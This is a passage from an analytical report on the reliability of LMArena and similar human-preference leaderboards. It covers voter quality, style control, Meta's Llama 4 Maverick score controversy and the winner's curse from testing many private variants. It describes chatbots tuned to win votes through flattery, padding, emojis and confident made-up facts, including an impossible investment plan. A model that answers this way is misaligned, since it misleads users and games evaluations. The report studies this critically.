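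The researchers attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality. Surge describes the same failure at a much higher rate.

The agreement figures are less reassuring than they look because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. One expert preferred it to Llama-2-13B in 89.4% of contests. Leaving ties aside, a voter who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with that expert just as often. The real crowd agreed with the expert only 72.8% of the time. When two judges both favour the same model this often, they will mostly agree even if they are responding to different things. The win rates that Chiang and colleagues report imply that crowd and expert would agree by chance alone in 67% to 75% of contests.

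The win rates are more informative. The crowd put the two models in the right order but understated the gap between them, preferring GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of contests, while the experts did so in 87% and 89%. On Arena's scale, again leaving ties aside, GPT-4-Turbo's lead is about 250 points with the crowd and about 330 and 370 with the experts.

Careless voting would have this effect. If some visitors click almost at random, every win rate moves towards 50%, so the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. A leaderboard can therefore be more reliable than the individual votes behind it. *VisionArena* gives some evidence of this. Four doctoral students judged 516 contests, and the ranking from their verdicts had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from users' votes, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is high given that users agreed with individual experts only 56% of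 the time when ties were included.

Averaging many votes cancels out voters' mistakes only if those mistakes don't favour particular models. If visitors miss errors more often in confident, well-formatted answers, models that write such answers will keep that advantage however many votes Arena collects.

Measuring this would require fact-checking contests between strong models with different styles. The newer comparisons use models closer to that description, but the experts for *VisionArena* and *Search Arena* gave their own preferences rather than checking facts. The three *Search Arena* experts agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, ties excluded. The test by Chiang and colleagues included fact-checking, but the models in each pair were so unequal that style was unlikely to change their order.

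### Recruited and verified voters

If the main problem with Arena's rankings is who votes, better-chosen voters should rank the models differently. Two companies have built leaderboards on this idea.

Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 participants from the United States and Britain, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics and paid £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models at once. The task typically took 15 minutes, and software warned anyone who was not making an effort.

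The other is Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, which is for verified people with one account each. They chat with models for their own purposes and are occasionally invited to compare two answers, but they can decline. According to a Scale manager in Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), voters are unpaid but get free access to expensive models. Scale is hardly neutral, since it sells data labelling and, as OODA Loop notes, had recently received $14.3 billion from Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick is on the leaderboard.

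Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led LMArena's sample ranking from July 2025, also came first on HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of 28 models. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), it came first on Showdown as well before any correction for style. Scale's style control moved it to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first. Correcting for length alone also moved Gemini to fourth.

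Selecting the voters did not remove the preference for length. On Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Showdown's users, nearly nine in ten of whom have a college degree, also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests they may take the delay as a sign of careful thought.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have led all three rankings because it was the best model, or because all three groups of voters liked the same things about it. Petrova and colleagues point out that it ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of standard tests. But those tests measure different abilities, so the lower rank does not prove the voters wrong.

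HUMAINE has the advantage of asking people several questions. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of cases when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may not have tested their safety. After a quarter of an hour, most people had a favourite but could not say which model was more trustworthy. Arena's visitors probably can't tell from a single exchange either.

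The rankings also differed from question to question. Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it interacted but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Age also affected the rankings. Magistral Medium was the favourite of Americans aged 18 to 34 but came fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Political affiliation and ethnicity made about half as much difference as age. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that groups of voters often have opposite preferences in Arena's data as well, so a single Arena score depends partly on who votes.

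A model's rank also depends on what voters ask. By March 2026 the chat version of GPT-5.2 shared first place in Scale AI's Showdown ranking, while the version that reasons at length before answering was 11th. The chat and reasoning versions of the original GPT-5 were 8th and 24th, out of 26 models. Scale's 2025 report compared Claude models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped on difficult prompts, but there were too few of these to affect the overall result. Scale also found that some reasoning models returned plain text where rivals used headings and lists, and that these plain-text models tended to rank lower. Someone who needs help with a hard problem could easily choose the wrong version from such a ranking.

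### Are voters' preferences the right target?

One defence of Arena is that a chatbot exists to satisfy its users, so their preferences are the right measure of its quality. Miroyan and colleagues support this with the good argument that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. An expert who prefers the other answer may have had a different purpose in mind. In the 2024 test, the Berkeley experts disagreed with each other mostly over prompts that had no single right answer.

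The French government runs its own arena. *compar:IA* (2026) presents the arena's ranking as a record of relative user preferences rather than performance on tasks, and warns that it depends on who votes and what they ask. This position is sound as long as the people who quote the ranking understand it the same way. A visitor who wants a friendlier letter and votes for it has made no mistake that an expert could correct.

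The argument is weaker where voters would change their minds if they knew more. The person who asked about cake pans would presumably have voted differently after baking the cake. Goedecke makes a similar point about work. Many people considered the Claude Sonnet models the best available for most of 2024, even though they did poorly on Arena. He thinks voters who compare answers for their own sake are easier to impress than people debugging a program, who soon find out whether the advice works. Preferences formed after using an answer are a better target than the ones Arena collects, which are formed after reading it.

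Style control subtracts the average advantage of a long or heavily formatted answer, whether or not the length was useful. Writing out the steps of a calculation, for example, makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges that a correction for length can't separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy, so it may take away credit that a model deserved. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the two.

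The correction also applies a single estimate of length's effect to every kind of prompt, although the votes on *Search Arena* suggest that length matters less than half as much for factual questions as it does overall. For a model that is always wordy, the correction relies on how voters responded to length in other models' answers.

If nobody measures a feature that appeals to voters, its effect stays in the score. Petrova and colleagues cite work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who found that assertive writing biases human feedback and that such feedback gives too little weight to factual errors. Arena's style terms count headings and bold text, but they don't account for assertiveness or irrelevant citations. A company that wanted to keep its rank after the correction could make its chatbot's answers shorter and more certain in tone. As with the invented versions A, B and C, removing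 only part of the appeal can still leave a worse model in first place.

Adjusting for style cannot correct for mistakes that voters missed, even if the list of style features is complete. If a visitor did not notice that the pans were different sizes, the vote contains no information about that mistake. In November 2025 Arena began ranking models on expert-level prompts drawn from real work. People who write such prompts are probably better at recognising a wrong answer, but they can still vote without checking.

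## Llama 4 Maverick, the second-ranked model the public did not receive

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised it with a score that ranked second on Arena. The score belonged to another version, which Meta had tuned to appeal to people and did not release. Arena later ranked the public version 32nd.

### A score from another model

Llama is Meta's family of language models, which anyone can download and run. Maverick was the larger of two Llama 4 models that Meta released on 5 April 2025. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them at a time, which keeps its running costs low. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), presented Maverick as the company's main model for assistants and chat. It claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to heise online's *Meta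 cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score was higher than GPT-4o's and slightly lower than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A reader could easily take "experimental chat version" to mean the model on offer, since the same post invited people to download Maverick that day. The cost claim was also misleading, because it paired one version's Arena score with the cost of running another. Developers usually pay for each token a model writes, so at the same price per token, a 1,000-word answer costs about ten times as much as a 100-word one. If the experimental version won votes by writing much more, it offered less value for money than Meta implied.

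The newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many users of the public model found that Maverick behaved drastically differently on Arena than elsewhere, even when they used the standing instructions that Meta recommended. It finds the explanation in the wording of the launch post, calls the results "fake", and objects that Meta did not release the model behind its main result. "Fake" goes too far, because the votes were real as far as anyone has shown, but Meta used them to advertise a model that had not received them.

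On 8 April Arena released the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles (paired contests). In an accompanying statement, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and update its policies. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that Arena's maintainers also apologised.

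The public version's result followed within days. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd on 12 April. Wiggers noted that it ranked below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What the voters chose

In the released battles, The Decoder found that the experimental version, which had earned the score of 1417, consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than its opponents, with frequent emoticons.

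A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog used Maverick's answers to write a mock recipe for winning on Arena, in which the model praises the user first, writes at least 1,000 words even if the question is simple, and adds emojis, numbered lists, bold text and a wacky persona. The commenter had trouble finding a Maverick answer that did not open by complimenting the question, and complained that the actual answer came after 500 words, if at all. The commenter guessed that this delay protected the model, because voters who would reject a wrong sum in the first line might miss it in the middle of a long text. Anyone with the released battles could test this guess by checking whether late errors lost the model fewer votes than early ones.

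This is one hostile reader's impression, but a more systematic comparison supports much of it. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool that measures the manner of a model's answers. For each pair of answers, an AI model picks the one that shows more of a certain trait, such as friendliness. The researchers then calculate

strength = (2p − 1) × v

Here v is the share of pairs in which the AI model picked one answer over the other, and p is the share of those picks that went to the model under study. The result, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of all pairs in which the model under study showed the trait more, minus the share in which it showed the trait less.

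Compared with the public Maverick, the Arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, which means it was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. It scored 0.92 both for complimenting the user and for being friendlier. Differences this large are unlikely to come from a few odd examples. But the labels came from an AI model and describe style, so they can't be used to judge whether the answers were right.

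In Surge AI's example of the style, someone asked the tuned Maverick "what time is it?" and received a list of options with bold text and emojis. Surge AI adds in a later post that the reply included paragraphs of flattery, and complains that the model used every trick except answering the question. A careful reader would accept that a chatbot without access to a clock cannot know the time, but would object that one sentence could have explained this and suggested checking a phone or computer.

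That answer wastes the user's time but doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, whereas some winning answers on Arena do mislead. In a battle that Surge published later, a visitor asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The losing answer was that this was mathematically impossible. The winning answer described it as "a thrilling challenge" and gave a five-year plan, with sample portfolios and a growth table that ended at the target. According to Surge, it also contained made-up financial figures for several real Indian companies.

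The money would have to grow about 25-fold every year. "Impossible" is slightly too strong mathematically, but it is much better advice than a plan. Unless the visitor was joking, a careful reader would have chosen the losing answer.

In another of these battles, the visitor asked for the top five companies to work for. The winning answer put five technology giants in the top five places on three lists (Fortune, Glassdoor and LinkedIn), and Surge says none of this was true. The losing answer named companies that do top such lists, with a warning that the rankings change from year to year.

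Surge does not name the winning models in these two battles, so they may have nothing to do with Maverick. Surge also had a commercial reason to pick striking cases, because it published them to launch Antidote, its own leaderboard with expert graders. The two cases still suggest checking, in the Maverick battles, whether a confident plan is feasible and whether the facts in a tidy list are real.

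Nobody seems to have published a systematic human re-rating of the Maverick battles. Surge reviewed 500 votes but does not say whether any involved Maverick. Critics have mostly shared the answers they found most absurd. These examples show that voters sometimes chose bad answers, but not how often they did, or how often the experimental version won because its answer was better.

### Meta's account

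Meta's first reply, to the news site The Verge, was rather evasive. In heise online's paraphrase, Meta said it experiments with all kinds of versions, had optimised this one for chat, and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online also notes in Meta's favour that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had entered this one under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". This is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking Arena's rules, but it does not excuse the launch post, where Meta never explained that the public model might score differently.

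Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, which would mean showing the model the questions and answers of a fixed test in advance. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote, according to The Decoder. Even if true, his denial does not address Arena's complaint, because Arena has no answer key and a company can tune a model for Arena's voters without using any test set.

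He also said the quality people were reporting was uneven because the services hosting the models needed several days to set them up properly. That may explain why the public Maverick worked better with one host than with another, but it cannot explain the whole contrast with Arena, where people had been using a different model.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in a passage Willison (2025) posted on 1 May. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", whereas the released version "has no tuning for that at all". He called many benchmarks easy to game and pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model, was not near the top of Arena. He said Meta would rather go by what people value in its products.

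Zuckerberg's statement is the clearest from Meta that the tuning produced the high rank. But he had a reason to put it this way, since it makes 32nd place look like restraint rather than weakness. Meta also listed the 1417 among the main takeaways of its launch post, which seems inconsistent with a low opinion of Arena scores.

The most quoted admission came around the start of 2026 from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. He told Heikkilä of the Financial Times, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, that the "results were fudged a little bit". Heikkilä adds, in her own words, that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* puts those words in quotation marks too, as if LeCun had said them. LeCun also told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole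 generative AI organisation.

LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he may not have seen it himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He also regards such models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and he was leaving to start a company with a different approach. His remark shows that he, at least, did not think the Arena entry was an innocent mix-up of names.

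If Heikkilä's paraphrase correctly refers to more than one benchmark, Meta may have switched models on others besides the Arena, though the interview doesn't identify any. That would be more serious, because readers usually treat those results as separate from the Arena score. For example, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's post, classes the Arena score of 1417 as a marketing claim and separates it from the benchmark results in Meta's technical documentation.

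Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs standard tests on many models, gave the public version of Maverick 49 points on its index at launch, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek's V3, according to The Decoder. Meta had claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks and performed comparably to V3 in reasoning and coding. The scores suggest that these claims were somewhat generous, but the index combines different tests from Meta's, so it cannot show that Meta used another model to get its figures.

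### Did the tuning make the model worse?

The case proves that Maverick's advertised rank did not describe the model people could download, and it is strong evidence that tuning for voters can greatly change a model's rank. Two versions of Maverick finished 30 places apart on the same site, and both Arena and Zuckerberg said that Meta had tuned the higher-ranked one. Some of that version's score of 1417 may have been luck, since Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before the launch. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because when researchers entered two identical copies of another model, only four models ranked between them.

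The Decoder cautions that the scores of neighbouring models were often very close, so the thirty-place gap may exaggerate the difference in votes. Measuring how much the tuning changed voters' choices would require comparing the two versions' scores from votes cast over the same period.

It is also unclear which features of the answers made the difference. With Arena's style control, which corrects for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. If length and formatting alone explained its lead, the correction would probably have brought it close to the public version. Perhaps voters liked the praise and friendliness, which the correction did not cover at the time. Very long answers may also have affected voters differently from the average effect that the correction assumes. Or the experimental version may have been more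 helpful. Goedecke concludes from the fall to 32nd that users might really prefer this kind of answer, and the wacky persona could be an improvement for someone who came to Arena to be entertained.

None of this shows that the tuning lowered the model's accuracy. The experimental version could have been as accurate as the public one and just given longer answers. But Meta reported in its launch post that, when it trained the public Maverick, too much imitation of example answers or too much training directly on preferred ones could reduce accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore kept both stages light. A version tuned harder for people's preferences might have lost accuracy in this way, but Meta has not explained how it made the experimental one.

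There is also some reason to expect the opposite, because Findeis and colleagues found that Arena's voters in general tended to choose the answer that an AI model had labelled as more factually correct. This tendency had a strength of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the tendency to choose the more verbose answer. Voters therefore seem to favour accuracy as well as length, although the AI model may have mistaken a confident tone for accuracy, as people do.

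The public version's record is mixed. It scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Artificial Analysis index, so its 32nd place on Arena probably made it look weaker than it was on ordinary tasks. But in a test by the fiction site Fiction.live, it correctly answered only 28.1% of comprehension questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. These results don't show whether the tuning did damage, because there are no matching results for the experimental version.

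Even if the tuning did lower Maverick's quality, people who downloaded the model were unaffected, because Meta gave them a version without it. They were harmed by choosing the model based on a score that their version could not match.

Someone could test the effect on accuracy with material that is already public. The released battles contain the experimental version's answers, and anyone can give the same prompts to the public version. People who know the subject would then check both sets of answers without knowing which version wrote them. The emojis would reveal the version, so an editor should first reduce each answer to a plain list of its claims. The checkers should record both the number and the proportion of claims that are wrong, because a 1,000-word answer has more room for mistakes than a 100-word one. Separate readers should see the full answers, judge whether each one dealt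 with the question, and record how long they took to decide.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If, for example, 20% of the public version's answers contained a serious error and 25% of the experimental version's did, the checkers would need about 1,100 answers from each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Arena released more than 2,000 battles, which might be enough, depending on how many prompts have checkable answers. Meta could run a simpler test by giving both versions the same questions with known answers.

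## Testing many variants and publishing the best

In the months before it launched Llama 4, Meta tested 27 unreleased models on Arena under code names such as "kronus", "goose" and "flywheel". This practice, known as private testing, lets a company see how voters rate each variant before it decides what to release. Arena gives the company the scores privately and publishes nothing about the variants the company drops, so readers see one score without knowing how many others the company could have published.

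### Counting the code names

Singh and colleagues gathered records of about 2 million battles, but Arena appears to remove private tests from the data it shares, so they looked for those tests on the site itself. From January to March 2025, their program started about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, and as a further precaution the program voted only for ties.

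In 5,864 battles, the researchers attributed 27 code-named models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta's total was 43 when they included models on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found no private models from academic labs.

There are small uncertainties in the finding that Meta tested 27 models. A model can be wrong about who made it, and some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, identified themselves as ChatGPT. The amount of evidence for each Meta model varies, from 73 replies for "kronus" to one for "unicorn-engine-4". The count could also be too low, because 14 code-named models never gave a usable answer and the program could easily have missed models that Arena rarely showed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* states in places that Meta tested all 27 in March, but the paper's own records place two on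 Arena in February. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* lists what Arena considers the paper's factual errors, and the count of 27 is not among them.

Less is known about what Meta did with the results. According to the abstract of the conference version of the paper by Singh and colleagues, one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second. The researchers never saw the private scores, so they can't say whether Meta published the highest-scoring variant or how far it scored above the rest. Some of the 27 may have been candidates for the smaller Llama 4 model rather than for Maverick.

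The practice may be older. A Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have developed and tested a new model within a week, so it must have been testing several at once. This is plausible, though Google would have needed only two.

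### Trials with Cohere's models

The researchers from Cohere began the study after noticing that Arena showed their company's Aya Expanse model less often than proprietary rivals. They had a commercial interest in the result, and so did Arena, which sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

To see how much private testing could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered pairs of Cohere models under code names. The first pair was the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that scored 1069 and 1052. Their margins of error imply a standard error (the typical size of a score's random error) of about 11 points, so the higher of two such scores would be about 6 points too high on average.

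The second pair consisted of two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1097 (margin of error +29/−25) and the other 1059 (+18/−23), with nine other models ranked between them. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the first version. But one pair is weak evidence of how much a company's variants usually differ, and the dispute with Arena largely depends on that.

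### What 27 tries are worth

Suppose a company tests 27 identical copies of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points. For contests between evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues give the standard error as

347.4 / √n

where n is the number of votes, so each copy would need about 1,200. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best copy will therefore appear about 20 points too high, and all of this is luck. Statisticians call this kind of inflation in a top score the winner's curse.

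The usual 95% confidence interval around the published score would not account for picking that score because it was high. When the score is the best of 27 identical copies of a model, the interval misses the true score about half the time.

Now suppose the variants differ in their true appeal to voters, meaning the score each would get with unlimited votes. If true appeal has a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise from limited votes has one of 10, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the best will be about 45 points above the average variant. True appeal accounts for 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%, of the variance in scores, and for the same share of the expected lead. So about 36 points of the lead will remain however many votes Arena collects, and about 9 are luck. Luck adds less than it does with identical copies because the highest score now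 depends mainly on true appeal.

The table gives average gains for other numbers of variants under the same assumptions.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical (all luck) | Gain if true appeal varies | Part of that gain that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 19 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 | 28 |
| 27 | 20 | 45 | 36 |
| 50 | 22 | 50 | 40 |

The first few extra variants help most. Going from 27 to 50 adds only about 4 lasting points.

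### A simulation with two answers

Singh and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of the gain. In a summary box in the revised version of their paper, they write that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and an appendix they write that 20 variants raise it by about 50. The gain should grow with the number of variants, so these figures can't describe the same simulation.

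In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena criticises a graph that shows a gain of 100 points after 20 variants. Arena objects that the researchers drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread and never simulated any battles. The revised paper describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry ratings, so the researchers seem to have redone the analysis, found a gain of about 50 points, and left the old claim in the summary.

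The higher claim is hard to believe. For the best of 10 variants to score 100 points above their average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is about the size of the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's sample ranking from July 2025. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27, which is possible for variants trained differently. But the researchers assumed the spread in their simulation and did not measure it.

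LMArena and Singh and colleagues give fairly similar estimates of how much luck alone can raise the best score. LMArena reports a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes in its own simulation, which started from real Arena data. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. They use the approximation σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N is the number of variants. This approximation is too high when N is this small, and the exact average is about 14 points.

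Arena's estimate of 11 points is low partly because it assumes 3,000 votes. At the current minimum of 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large, which would raise the estimate to about 19 points.

### Is choosing the most popular variant a fault?

Arena's main reply to the concern about luck is that its effect on scores fades. *Feedback on Figure 7* gives a formula in which the bias grows with the logarithm of the number of variants and shrinks as the number of battles rises. It adds that Arena keeps testing models on new prompts from new visitors, so there is no reason to expect the earlier luck to recur.

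The excess score from luck shrinks faster if Arena discards the old votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the 1,200 that made one of the 27 identical copies look best, that copy's expected excess falls from 20 points to about 7.5. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected excess drops to zero immediately.

Fresh votes do not remove the 36 points that come from real appeal, and Arena does not think they should. *Feedback on Figure 7* accuses the researchers of confusing luck with real differences between variants, and says that helping a company select its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". This is a reasonable position. In the example, voters would prefer the chosen variant to an average one about 55% of the time, and the leaderboard will correctly show which released model voters like most.

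One simulation by Singh and colleagues is less damaging to the leaderboard than they suggest. In it, company A's models are weaker on average than company B's, but A ranks higher because it tests many and publishes the best, while B enters just one. If A's chosen model scored higher only by luck, the ranking is wrong. But if voters really prefer it to B's entry, the ranking of the two released models is correct, though it doesn't show that A generally builds better models.

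B can still complain if it had several candidates and did not know that LMArena would test them all. LMArena says it gave no company special treatment. It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, accepts as many variants from any company as its capacity allows, and tested nine unreleased models for Cohere from January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, LMArena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy did not. Singh and colleagues also say that Cohere had never tested privately before the experiments for their study.

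The more serious objection is that voters reward style as well as quality. Suppose each variant's appeal to voters is the sum of its quality and its style, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The 45-point lead then consists, on average, of about 18 points of quality, 18 of style and 9 of luck. Fresh votes would remove the 9 points of luck but not the 18 points of style.

Picking the top-scoring variant can lower quality when more attractive style comes at the expense of quality, as in the example of versions A, B and C. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and style one of 24.5, with a correlation of −0.61, so that higher-quality variants tend to have less attractive style. True appeal still has a standard deviation of 20, and the winner still scores about 45 points above the average variant, but its quality is now, on average, 4 to 5 points below that of the average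 variant. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published quality measurements to replace them. The example shows that LMArena overstates its case when it says that any non-trivial boost must come from "substantial model improvements", unless improvement just means winning more votes.

LMArena has also argued that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so no model can prepare for them, however many variants a company runs. This addresses the concern that companies memorise prompts, but a company can still gain by picking a variant for its style, because a model that flatters people will also flatter them on new questions.

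### The winner's curse on fixed tests

Fixed tests have the same problem, with questions in place of votes. A test covers only a sample of the tasks that a buyer might care about, and the top model may have been lucky in the sample. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. (SOTA stands for "state of the art", which is what companies call a record score.)

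On SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of SWE-bench, they had the results of 173 entries on 500 tasks. They used a form of the bootstrap, which estimates how much luck affects a result by repeatedly resampling the data. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models by their scores on this sample. They then measured how far the top-ranked model's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, they averaged the excess and multiplied it by √(268/500), about 0.73, because a score on 500 tasks is less noisy than one on 268.

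Xu and colleagues used smaller samples because an ordinary bootstrap, with 500 tasks in each draw, can fail when several models are nearly tied. Small gaps that arose by luck in the original results would carry over into every draw, and the method would partly treat them as real differences. With fewer tasks in each draw, the noise from resampling is large enough to outweigh those gaps.

The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The estimated inflation of 0.9 points was larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record in 2025. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven.

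Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, it reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

The correction only covers selection among the entries on the leaderboard. If a company tested 27 versions privately and submitted one, the correction can't account for that selection because the other 26 aren't in the results. Companies can run SWE-bench as often as they like, so they may have tested far more unpublished variants on it than Arena has ever hosted. The method also can't detect faulty tests or memorised solutions, because both would affect the resampled tasks too.

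### Disclosure and limits

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation is that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and not let companies withdraw any. The winner's score would still be just as inflated, but readers could correct it. With all 27 scores from the example, they could calculate a variance of about 500, subtract the 100 that comes from noise, and conclude that about 80% of the winner's lead was real.

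Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that once testing of a public model begins, Arena cannot pause or end it and will release the score. But the policy allows a company to withdraw an unreleased model, and only that company receives the results of its private tests.

Companies may have good reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but Arena could respect these and still disclose the selection. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* said that LMArena might release data on unlisted models under the label "anonymous". Readers could not count the variants behind each release from anonymous scores alone. Arena could print the number of variants a company had tested and the spread of their scores next to each new model, without naming or describing the variants.

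Disclosure could also push companies to choose variants with their own paid raters before submitting to Arena. This would solve the problem of luck, since the votes behind the published score would play no part in the choice. But companies would still select variants for their appeal to raters, and nobody outside the company would know.

Singh and colleagues also propose a published limit on private variants, for example three per company at a time. In the worked example, testing three variants instead of 27 reduces the expected gain from 45 points to 19. But a company could still test 27 variants in nine successive groups of three, so the limit would have to apply to the total for each release. A limit would also prevent some useful selection, since a company with ten candidates could test only three and might miss a good one. Fairness is a stronger reason for a limit, because each variant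 a company tests also gives it more of Arena's data.

### The "preliminary" label

In its reply to the paper, LMArena promised to mark a released model's score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

LMArena's September 2025 policy differs from this promise. The label is now called "preliminary" and applies to any model that a company tested anonymously and then released, even if there was only one variant. The wider scope is an improvement, because two variants are enough to produce some bias. But the label now stays until Arena has collected "enough" fresh votes, and the policy doesn't give a number. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the label was introduced on 18 September 2025, and the latest policy still uses the word "enough".

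Readers need the missing number to judge when a score has become reliable. A score based only on 2,000 fresh votes would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, compared with 22 for 1,000 votes. The policy also doesn't say that Arena drops the older votes when it removes the label. If Arena still counts them, the score will still include some of the luck.

Arena can leave old votes out of a model's score. It says that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but gives no reason. If Arena left out the votes from private testing for every model tested that way, the winner's curse from that testing would disappear from the published scores, though the margins of error would be wider at first.

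A newer rule addresses the problem with the Maverick launch, in which the model that earned the score was not the one released for download. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version dated 30 April 2026) allows a company to have a model ranked shortly before its public release. The company must announce that the release will follow within two weeks and confirm in writing that the ranked and public models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the ranked model until it can test the public one. The rule makes it harder to advertise one model with another's score, but it does not require the company to disclose how many variants it tried.

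### Rank intervals

Many disputes over first place would be less heated if leaderboards showed how uncertain the order is. Xu and colleagues use their resampled rankings to give each model a range of plausible ranks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two models came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings, and the third in 26.4%, with ties for first split equally among the tied models. The 80% interval for both leaders ran from first to sixth place.

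They then group the models into tiers. Starting with the leader, they add the next model down as long as all the intervals in the group have at least one rank in common. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 models. A buyer could reasonably choose among these by price or speed, since the test results don't show which is best. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading tier contains more than one model.

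Close races also make the top of Arena fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched 57,477 Arena votes for the ones that most influenced the ranking, and found that removing just two of them changed which model came first. The top two models were practically tied, which a numbered list doesn't show. The result doesn't mean that the ranking as a whole is arbitrary, because removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

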